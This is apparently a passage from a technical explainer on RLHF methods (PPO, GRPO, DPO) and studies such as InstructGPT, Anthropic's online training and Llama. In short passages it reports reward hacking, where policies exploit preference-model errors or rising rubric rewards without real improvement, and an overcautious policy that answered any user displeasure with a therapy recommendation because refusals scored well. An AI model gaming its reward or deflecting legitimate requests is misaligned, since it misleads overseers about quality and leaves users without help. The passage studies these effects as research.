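$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

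The sum is the expected score. The other term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty helps keep the text fluent and varied, and it limits how far the policy can shift towards answers that the preference model scores too highly.

We can find the best policy without any training. Writing both terms as one average over answers drawn from $\pi$ gives

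$$J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The product inside the first logarithm looks like a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum over all answers, and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

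With $\beta=1$, the multipliers for B, C and A are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.50, 1.09 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 2.33, gives 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32. The table compares this policy with the others.

| Policy | B | C | A | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
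| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.92 |

By definition, the optimal policy earns the highest average score possible within a given distance of the reference model. Best-of-2 comes close, averaging 0.94 at a KL divergence of 0.14, where the best possible average is 0.96.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a way of updating a belief. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because the constant cancels when we divide by $Z$, so it does not matter that the comparison loss leaves this constant undetermined. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. An answer that the reference model would never write stays at probability zero whatever its score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)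 explains that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the reference model could write.

Developers can also apply the score in stages. If they train to the optimum with $\beta=1$, make the result the new reference model (a reset) and train again, they apply the factor $e^{r}$ twice, which gives the same policy as $\beta=0.5$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this equivalence for any number of resets. In its experiments, the two procedures reached similar preference-model scores, but true quality was significantly higher with resets. The formula describes only the optimum, and the way training reaches a given score may affect the quality of the result.

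In practice, training rarely gets close to the optimum. Ouyang and colleagues used $\beta=0.02$ for InstructGPT. At that value, a score advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{50}$ (about $5\times10^{21}$), so the optimal policy would produce almost nothing but the highest-scoring answers. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The KL divergence in their runs usually stayed below 100, for a penalty of less than 0.1 points of score. In runs like these, the policy probably stays near the reference model mostly because training takes small steps and stops early.

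### One step of PPO

For real text, $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute, so reinforcement learning moves towards the optimum in small steps. The policy generates some answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes answers that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely. An answer's advantage is its actual result minus the expected one. If we ignore the KL penalty, the expected score under the reference model in the example is 0.6, so A has an advantage of 1.4, C of 0.4 and B of −0.6. Unlike imitation, this method directly lowers the probability of B.

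Most early work on RLHF used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. A step starts with a batch of prompts, and the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes an answer to each. The preference model scores the whole answer, and the reference model supplies its own probability for every token. Each token $t$ then receives a reward

$$R_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

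and the last token also receives the preference model's score, $r(x,y)$. Over many sampled answers, the average total reward equals the objective above.

Another network, the value function or critic, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, the advantage of a token is the reward that actually followed minus this prediction:

$$A_t=\sum_{s=t}^{T}R_s-V(x,y_{<t})$$

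PPO then adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to increase

$$\sum_t\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability increases the objective only up to 0.12, which limits how much a few lucky samples can change the policy at once. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 0.08.

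Clipping matters because the policy changes while it is training on the same batch. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 answers into eight parts and updated the weights after each part. Bai and colleagues trained on the same answers up to four times, and found that more passes usually made training more stable. The critic trains at the same time to predict the rewards better. The policy then writes a new batch of answers, and the process repeats.

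### How GRPO differs

PPO needs four models: the policy, the reference model, the preference model and the critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the critic. The critic is usually as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so removing it saves a lot of memory. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the critic is also hard to train for language models, because usually only the last token receives a score.

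In GRPO, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the group's average replaces the critic's prediction:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four summaries, B, B, C and A, with scores 0, 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting the mean, 0.75, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.83, gives advantages of −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Every token in a summary gets that summary's advantage, whereas PPO's critic can in principle give tokens different advantages depending on which part of an answer made it better or worse.

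GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the objective itself. In the version used for DeepSeek-V3, training increases

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,(u_i-\log u_i-1)\Big],\qquad u_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability ratio for the whole answer. The last part estimates the KL divergence. It is zero when the two models give an answer the same probability and positive otherwise. If the answers come from $\pi_\theta$, the average of $u_i$ is 1, so the average of the whole expression is the average of $-\log u_i$, which is the KL divergence.

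Other versions compute the ratio for each token, and some drop the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does both, with rewards from a program that checks mathematical answers. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same optimum applies whether the reward comes from a preference model or a program. But PPO and GRPO both optimise approximations of the objective, so neither is certain to reach that optimum.

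When the scores come from a preference model, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO learn as much from a meaningless difference between near-equal answers as from a real one. If the four summaries had scored 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, their advantages would have been exactly the same as before. This scaling worsens the problem that Viswanathan and colleagues found with continuous scores.

### InstructGPT

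InstructGPT was the first widely known language model trained with the full procedure on a broad range of requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al.) describes how OpenAI trained it from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model.

A preference model can help researchers choose between models as well as between answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers that the contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The model began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured in the usual way by its loss on held-out examples. But the preference model's scores and people's ratings kept improving, so the researchers trained for 16 passes and used the scores to choose the final version.

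The contractors also ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts as data for the preference model. The reinforcement learning stage used PPO on about 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. The policy generated 256,000 answers in 500 batches of 512. The critic started as a copy of the preference model.

PPO made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Increasing $\beta$ did not solve this. It lowered the scores considerably, and two of the tests never fully recovered. Mixing in ordinary pre-training text worked better:

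$$J(\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

Here the second term rewards the policy for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data, with $\gamma$ set to 27.8. This reduced the drops in performance on all the tests, although some remained. Staying close to the reference model on customers' prompts does not seem to fully protect the model's abilities on other tasks.

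Labellers preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 85% of the time over those from GPT-3, and 71% of the time over those from GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. They even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks where an answer should use only the information supplied, such as summarisation, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

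GPT-3 had not been trained on instructions, so those comparisons cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effect of imitation. The comparison with the imitation-trained model of the same size is more informative. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time there, though it drew on human rankings for an extra 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much computation as the final imitation stage, but less than 2% of what GPT-3's pre-training had needed.

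The model also picked up some of the labellers' habits through the scores. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect this happened because they had told labellers to reward modesty about uncertain claims, and the preference model learned to favour hedging in general.

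### Bai and colleagues: new comparisons every week

At about the same time, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chat assistant without any human-written examples to imitate. They began with Askell and colleagues' context-distilled model. Paid workers held conversations with it, saw two replies at each turn, and chose one. Some workers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the worse one.

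| Model that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model with best-of-n, usually n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | none |

The last row came from about five weeks of iterated online training. Roughly once a week, the researchers trained new preference models on all the comparisons so far, used them to train new policies with PPO, and gave those policies to the workers to collect more comparisons. They needed fresh data because a better policy produces replies that score near the top of the preference model's range, where it had few training examples. Good replies are also harder to tell apart. The final preference model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time for replies from the original model, 70% for best-of-n replies and 67% for replies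 from the trained policies.

The online policies had more data and better training settings than earlier ones, so the researchers ran a controlled test. They trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons of the original model's replies, and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each row of the table. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This shows that comparisons of better replies are more useful for training, but the mixture also included best-of-n replies, so the test does not show how much the weekly updates contributed.

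Early on, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, because a refusal or a standard piece of advice was enough to get a high harmlessness score. This problem came from how workers collected the harmfulness data. They always continued the conversation with the more harmful reply, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a bad request. Training on a larger share of requests for help partly solved the problem. The researchers recommend asking workers to choose the best reply instead.

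#### Score and distance

During much of training, the policy's average score rose nearly linearly with the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The researchers explain this as follows. If the policy changes by a small amount $\delta$, the score changes in proportion to $\delta$, because the starting policy had not been optimised for the score. The KL divergence grows in proportion to $\delta^2$, because it is at its minimum of zero when the two policies are equal. The gain in score is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$.

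The three summaries follow the same rule surprisingly well. At $\beta=1$, the gain in average score is 0.50 and the square root of the KL divergence is 0.51. At $\beta=0.5$, both are 0.96, even though the policy has changed a lot by then.

The lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel, so a developer might be able to use a small model to predict how a large one will respond to training. The researchers also speculate that a straight line means training is selecting among things the model could already do, while a departure from it means the model is learning something new. The argument about small changes does not depend on this speculation.

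#### A second opinion on the score

A rising score might mean the policy is improving, or that it is exploiting mistakes in the preference model. Asking people to judge the outputs at every stage of training would be slow, so the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They trained policies with one preference model and checked the results with the other, much as researchers usually test a model on data it has not seen.

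The two preference models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that part of the further gain did not reflect better answers. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. Comparing scores in this way can miss errors, because two preference models built from the same language model and the same kind of data may share the same weaknesses. If both overrate long answers, their scores will still match while the answers get worse.

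Workers preferred the final model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warn that this may not carry over to real tasks. By a very rough comparison, a single sample from the final policies, which were trained with reinforcement learning, was also at least as good as the best of 64 samples from the context-distilled model.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

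Meta used both rejection-sampling fine-tuning and PPO for *Llama 2* (2023). It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, again in weekly batches, and trained separate preference models for helpfulness and safety. It stopped at only 27,540 examples for imitation because the model's own answers were often as good as the ones people had written, and it spent the effort on comparisons instead.

The researchers trained five successive versions of the chat model. Up to the fourth, they used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, wrote several answers to each prompt and then trained on the best one. The smaller models also trained on the largest model's best answers. At first, each version learned only from samples of the version before it. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems, so the researchers added the best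 samples from all earlier rounds to the training data, which they say solved the problem.

After the fourth version, they added PPO on top of rejection sampling. The reward was the safety score if a prompt looked risky or the answer scored below 0.15 for safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise. They describe the two methods as differing in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many answers to each prompt from the same policy, while PPO draws one answer per prompt from a policy that is updated after each batch. A PPO run for the largest model took 200 to 400 rounds of about five and a half minutes each, or between 18 and 37 hours.

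A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a final recipe without reinforcement learning. In each of six rounds, Meta trained a preference model on all the comparisons collected so far. The best available policy generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, the preference model selected the best one, and Meta added the selected answers to the data for imitation learning. Meta also trained the policy directly on the human comparisons using DPO, which needs no separate preference model. The researchers also tried PPO, but report that DPO needed less computation for large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions. They publish no figures for this comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the result depended on how they set up PPO.

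The preference model also helped to clean the training data. An example counted as high quality if its score was in the top quarter or if Llama 3 gave it full marks. The two tests often gave different results, possibly in part because scores for different prompts are not directly comparable. Accepting examples that passed either test worked best.

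## Why train a separate scorer when comparisons can train the model directly?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Meta used for Llama 3, trains a policy directly on comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) from the same objective that PPO optimises. It is not obvious why many developers still train a scorer first if comparisons can train the policy in one step.

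### From the optimum to a loss

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$. Normally we start with the scores and want the policy. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the score instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text, but the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. If we replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, the usual comparison loss becomes

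$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{good}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{good}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{bad}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{bad}}\mid x)}\right)$$

Each term in the brackets is a score for an answer, based on how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under the reference model. A policy used to score answers in this way is an implicit reward model.

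The three summaries show that the formula works. B, C and A had scores of 0, 1 and 2, and we already know the best policy for $\beta=1$.

| Summary | Reference model | Best policy | Log of the ratio | After adding 0.844 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.500 | 0.215 | −0.844 | 0 |
| C | 0.400 | 0.467 | 0.156 | 1 |
| A | 0.100 | 0.318 | 1.156 | 2 |

The constant 0.844 is $\log Z$, where $Z$ is 2.326. With $\beta=0.5$, the best policy is different, but multiplying its log-ratios by 0.5 gives −1.09, −0.09 and 0.91, which are again 0, 1 and 2, each minus a constant (1.09).

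Rafailov and colleagues also prove that scores written in this form can represent any set of Bradley–Terry preferences, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. Scores that differ only by a constant for each prompt are equivalent. Exactly one of them makes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ add up to 1 over all answers, and DPO uses that one. In the example, it is the column of log-ratios.

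### What a DPO update does

Each update raises the log-probability of the good answer and lowers that of the bad one. Updates are largest when the model confidently ranks the two in the wrong order, as they are for an ordinary preference model. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

DPO needs only two of PPO's four models, the policy and the reference model. It also generates no text during training, which saves a lot of computation.

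However, the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the good answer becomes less likely. Suppose training on a comparison that prefers A to B lowers A's probability from 0.10 to 0.08 and B's from 0.50 to 0.10. With $\beta=1$, the implicit scores are now −0.22 and −1.61, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.22. C, which was not in the comparison, now has the remaining probability of 0.82. A real policy could move probability to answers that no rater has seen. In reinforcement learning, the policy would sample some of those answers, and the preference model would score them.

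In the first tests, DPO still did better than PPO. In one, models continued film reviews in a positive tone, and an existing classifier provided the true score. DPO scored higher than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the true score. Errors in a learned scorer can't explain that result, so PPO must have optimised the objective less well.

Rafailov and colleagues then used DPO to train a 6-billion-parameter model on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had been trained on, the win rate against human summaries was 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

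### Two routes to the same policy

Later studies mostly favoured training a separate scorer. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) cite academic, industrial and open-source studies in which two-stage training, which fits a scorer and then uses it to label fresh samples from the policy, beat direct training on a fixed set of comparisons. They find this odd because a scorer fitted to the comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. Sampling from the policy doesn't add any either, since the scorer labels the samples, not a person.

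They also prove that under ideal conditions the two routes end at the same policy. If the preference model can represent exactly the scores that a policy can represent implicitly, both methods minimise the same loss on the same data over the same set of functions, so they find the same scores. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy for those scores, which is the policy DPO has already found. In the example, multiplying the reference probabilities by $e$ to the power of the log-ratios in the table gives the probabilities in the best-policy column.

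This holds for any number of comparisons, whichever answers they cover. But it requires exact optimisation, equally flexible scorers and policies, and a network that can represent the best policy.

Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for imitation learning. The SPIN method trains a policy to favour human examples over its own samples. In its simplest version, the updates from the policy's own samples average out to zero, leaving only the ordinary imitation update, so sampling again brings no benefit in theory.

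### The same data, with and without a scorer

To find out where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on summaries of Reddit posts. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. After imitation training, they trained one copy of each model with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons and another copy as a preference model on the same comparisons.

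For two-stage training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the preference model ranked them. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries of each post and trained the policy on these new pairs with DPO. Both routes used DPO with the same settings, so any difference between them could not be due to the optimiser, whereas in comparisons of DPO with PPO it could.

The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds and used GPT-4o to judge the results. When both routes started from the imitation-trained model, two-stage training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the comparisons. Two-stage training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without any new human data, and a second pass of ordinary DPO did not match this improvement. The two-stage policies also did better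 on the training objective itself, so they were not just exploiting biases in GPT-4o's judgments.

### Explanations that fell short

Swamy and colleagues considered five existing or plausible explanations. They claim that none accounts for the whole gap, though they don't rule out that each has some effect.

Fresh samples may be valuable in themselves because they reflect what the policy currently does. The researchers object that the labels on those samples come from a scorer trained on the old data. In principle, one could compute the best policy for that scorer without any sampling.

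This objection is weaker in practice, where nobody can compute that policy. In *WildReward* (2026), researchers used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own answers, labelled by a scorer. The model barely improved when they sampled all the answers before training, but it did improve when they sampled new ones throughout. They also sampled eight answers per prompt instead of four in the second case, so the timing was not the only difference. Swamy and colleagues saw a large gain even though they sampled all their answers in advance, perhaps because their policies had more left to learn than Llama, which Meta had already trained on preferences.

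The gap may also arise because DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model on answers outside the data, as in the example where C gained probability. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but they cite earlier work in which adding an explicit KL penalty on the policy's own samples did not fully close the gap. In their own experiment, both routes used the same form of regularisation.

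Extra samples might also make the optimisation easier even if they add no information, just as extra filled-in squares make a sudoku easier. The researchers tested this by having the policy summarise almost three times as many posts and the scorer rank the summaries, but the win rate hardly changed.

Preference models might also make better use of varied data, and the human comparisons came from many different policies. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset from the imitation-trained model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the better one in each pair. Two-stage training still improved a policy already trained with DPO, but when it started from the imitation-trained model, it only about matched ordinary DPO. The researchers expected this, because the scorer was relabelling the same kind of samples. Still, the result suggests that part of the gap in the main experiment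 was due to the source of the samples.

The last candidate explanation is that preference models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues found that they ranked answers more accurately than policies used as scorers, even on held-out pairs similar to the training data. Dividing the policy's probabilities by the reference model's made its rankings even less accurate. The three methods came in the same order when each was used to choose the best of many samples. But this doesn't explain why two models with the same starting point and training data should differ.

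### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that good answers are harder to produce than to recognise. In their example of a maze, a model can judge a route just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to know the right direction at every junction to produce one.

They argue that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough for both. A preference model can therefore learn a fairly simple rule for judging summaries from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple rule, while DPO has to search among all policies. They prove that if DPO could search only that smaller set, the two methods would again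 produce the same result, provided the networks can represent the solutions. But the only practical way they know to restrict the search is to train the scorer first.

A policy is more complicated than a scorer because it has to choose each token before the answer is complete. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the next token $a$, after the text $s$ so far, a probability proportional to

$$\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }s,a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}$$

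Suppose summaries A and C begin with one word and B begins with another. To give the shared first word its correct probability of 0.785, the policy has to combine the scores of A and C before it has written either. A preference model only needs to score a finished summary. DPO's implicit scorer is built from the policy's token probabilities, so DPO still has to learn the harder function.

The researchers cite the scorer's size as evidence that judging these summaries is relatively easy. A preference model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Ouyang and colleagues also used a preference model far smaller than their policy. This suggests that ranking summaries needs little capacity, though 93,000 comparisons may have been too few for a larger scorer to show its advantage.

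If this explanation is right, two-stage training should lose its advantage when judging is about as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first had the policy write two-word summaries, which left it almost nothing to plan, and used GPT-4o to supply and judge the comparisons. Two-stage training improved on DPO by at most about one percentage point.

The next experiment used full summaries again but measured quality with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order in the summary being judged. A scorer needs to know the reference summary to apply this measure, and a policy that knew it could copy it. Two-stage training did no better than DPO, but a second pass of DPO helped slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

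Both results are consistent with the explanation, though either could have refuted it. But a scorer that can't predict the reference summary would rank summaries poorly, and so bring no benefit, however easy or hard they were to write. The explanation also predicts that DPO should catch up with enough comparisons. The gap did not shrink over the range the researchers tested, which they take to mean that summarisation would need far more data.

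### A policy that judges without being able to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge part of this account. They prove that a policy can learn to recognise good answers without learning to generate them, so a need to learn both does not explain why it is a poor scorer.

The implicit score depends on the ratio of two probabilities, which can be large even when both are tiny. Suppose a task has correct and incorrect answers, and we want every correct answer to score at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. We can multiply the reference probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. The resulting policy ranks every pair correctly, but its total probability of generating a correct answer is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's. If the reference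 model succeeds once in a billion attempts and $\delta/\beta=5$, the new policy succeeds only about once in seven million.

Razin and colleagues also showed this in practice with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check, but computer scientists believe they are hard to find in general. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of valid and invalid routes. When used as a scorer, the policy ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary preference model. But the policy could not generate a single valid route, even for the networks in its training set.

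They argue instead that implicit reward models rely too much on particular words. To see why, suppose that training changes only the output layer. After one update on a pair, an ordinary preference model's score for some other answer $y$ changes in proportion to

$$h_y\cdot(h_{\text{good}}-h_{\text{bad}})$$

where each $h$ is the vector at the end of an answer. These vectors largely reflect meaning, so a summary that says the flatmate "owes two months' rent" and one that says the flatmate "hasn't paid since March" should both gain.

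For a policy, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. Probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so making "owes" more likely tends to make "hasn't" less likely in the same place. Training on a good summary can therefore lower the score of another good summary that uses different words. For the extreme case where answers are one token long and the vectors are fixed, the researchers prove that the policy does no better than guessing on pairs of tokens it has not trained on, while a preference model can rank those pairs correctly if the vectors are suitable.

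In a small experiment, researchers trained both kinds of scorer, preference models and policies, to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree. Both ranked every pair of original replies correctly. When the researchers reworded the replies, the preference models still ranked every pair correctly, but the policies ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made the policies favour the reworded replies that disagreed.

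They then compared the two on public datasets, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The figures are average percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Preference model | Policy as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same chat, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
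| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another test | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Preference models did better than policies on chat and were much more robust to changes of wording. But after training on chat, policies were almost 10 points better at judging mathematics and code. Reliance on wording does not explain this result, and Razin and colleagues do not identify the cause.

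*RMGAP* (2026) tests how well scorers handle varied preferences. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for a strong preference model of the same size. This result also favours a separate scorer, but the two models had different starting points and training data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

### Where the two accounts conflict

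Razin and colleagues disagree with Swamy and colleagues about why a policy is a worse scorer than a separate model. Swamy and colleagues argue that a policy is less accurate on held-out pairs because it is more complex, and they count its lower accuracy as support for their explanation. Razin and colleagues reply that a policy can rank answers accurately without learning to write them. Their theorem shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find them, but training did find one in their experiment with Hamiltonian cycles. Razin and colleagues have the better evidence on this point, because they also tested their own explanation directly by rewording answers.

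The two papers give compatible explanations of why DPO often produces a worse policy. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may be part of the reason. In their experiment, the policy learned to tell good routes from bad ones but still could not write a good one, which illustrates the gap. They add that reliance on particular words may be another cause.

Swamy and colleagues' tests only partly separate these causes. ROUGE-L rewards exact wording, so a policy that relies too heavily on wording would score only slightly worse on it, and either cause could explain why two-stage training lost its advantage there. The results for two-word summaries fit the generation–verification gap better, because Razin and colleagues' theory predicts trouble with unfamiliar words even in very short answers. A more decisive test would use a task where good answers vary widely in wording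 but are as hard to judge as to write. If two-stage training still did better, reliance on exact wording would be the more likely cause.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) is consistent with both papers. It finds that when scorers and policies are equally flexible, neither route is consistently better in theory, and the difference between the resulting policies reflects the quality of the explicit or implicit scores. For a developer, keeping the scores accurate on the answers the policy will write therefore matters more than whether the method has one stage or two.

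### When nobody can check the answer

Much of what people ask of a language model has no definite right answer, unlike finding a valid route or solving a maze. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of generation–verification gap. A computational gap exists when a solution is harder to find than to check. A factual gap is like the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. An aesthetic gap, the hardest to measure, is the difference between recognising fine writing and being able to produce it.

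The researchers trained eight models on 150 invented facts and found that each model learned to confirm a fact before it could state it. The gap usually closed with more training, but opened again when the models went on to train on other material. The gap therefore depends on how much a model has trained on a task, as well as on the task itself. Verification did worse than generation when the researchers changed a fact. After training on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct.

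Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, looked for an aesthetic gap in short fiction. They define the gap as the average quality of the story a model picks from $N$ of its own, minus the average quality of a single story. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters each compared all their own stories in pairs and picked the one that won most often. The paper used GPT-5.2's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. GPT-5.2 preferred the picked stories to single samples more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model.

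They then used this ability for training. A frozen copy of the original model compares each of the policy's stories with the others in its group, on one criterion at a time, such as whether the plot is coherent. A story's reward on that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, the researchers add a criterion. The new one gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. They do this because with a fixed rubric, rewards kept rising while the stories stopped improving.

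Three professional annotators preferred stories from the trained 4-billion-parameter model to those from the original model 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, scores rose by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training with a fixed rubric. On the part of the test whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed, scores rose by 25.4%, compared with 7.5% for the fixed rubric.

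These results show that a model's own judgements can improve its writing without new human comparisons or a stronger judge. But people wrote the criteria, and for HealthBench the researchers built them from the test's rubrics, so the training received outside information about what counts as good. The researchers also did not compare their method with DPO on the same judgements. Their work supports the claim that recognising good stories is easier than writing them, but does not show that this difference explains why two-stage training beats direct training.

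Developers also can't assume that every model judges creative work well. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared base models with versions that had been trained further. When asked which of two stories was more creative, every further-trained model failed a basic check that both base models passed. The further training had made the models' own writing more predictable but hardly increased their preference for predictable stories when judging. Motwani and colleagues asked their trained judge about specific qualities rather than creativity in general, which may be one reason it was still useful.

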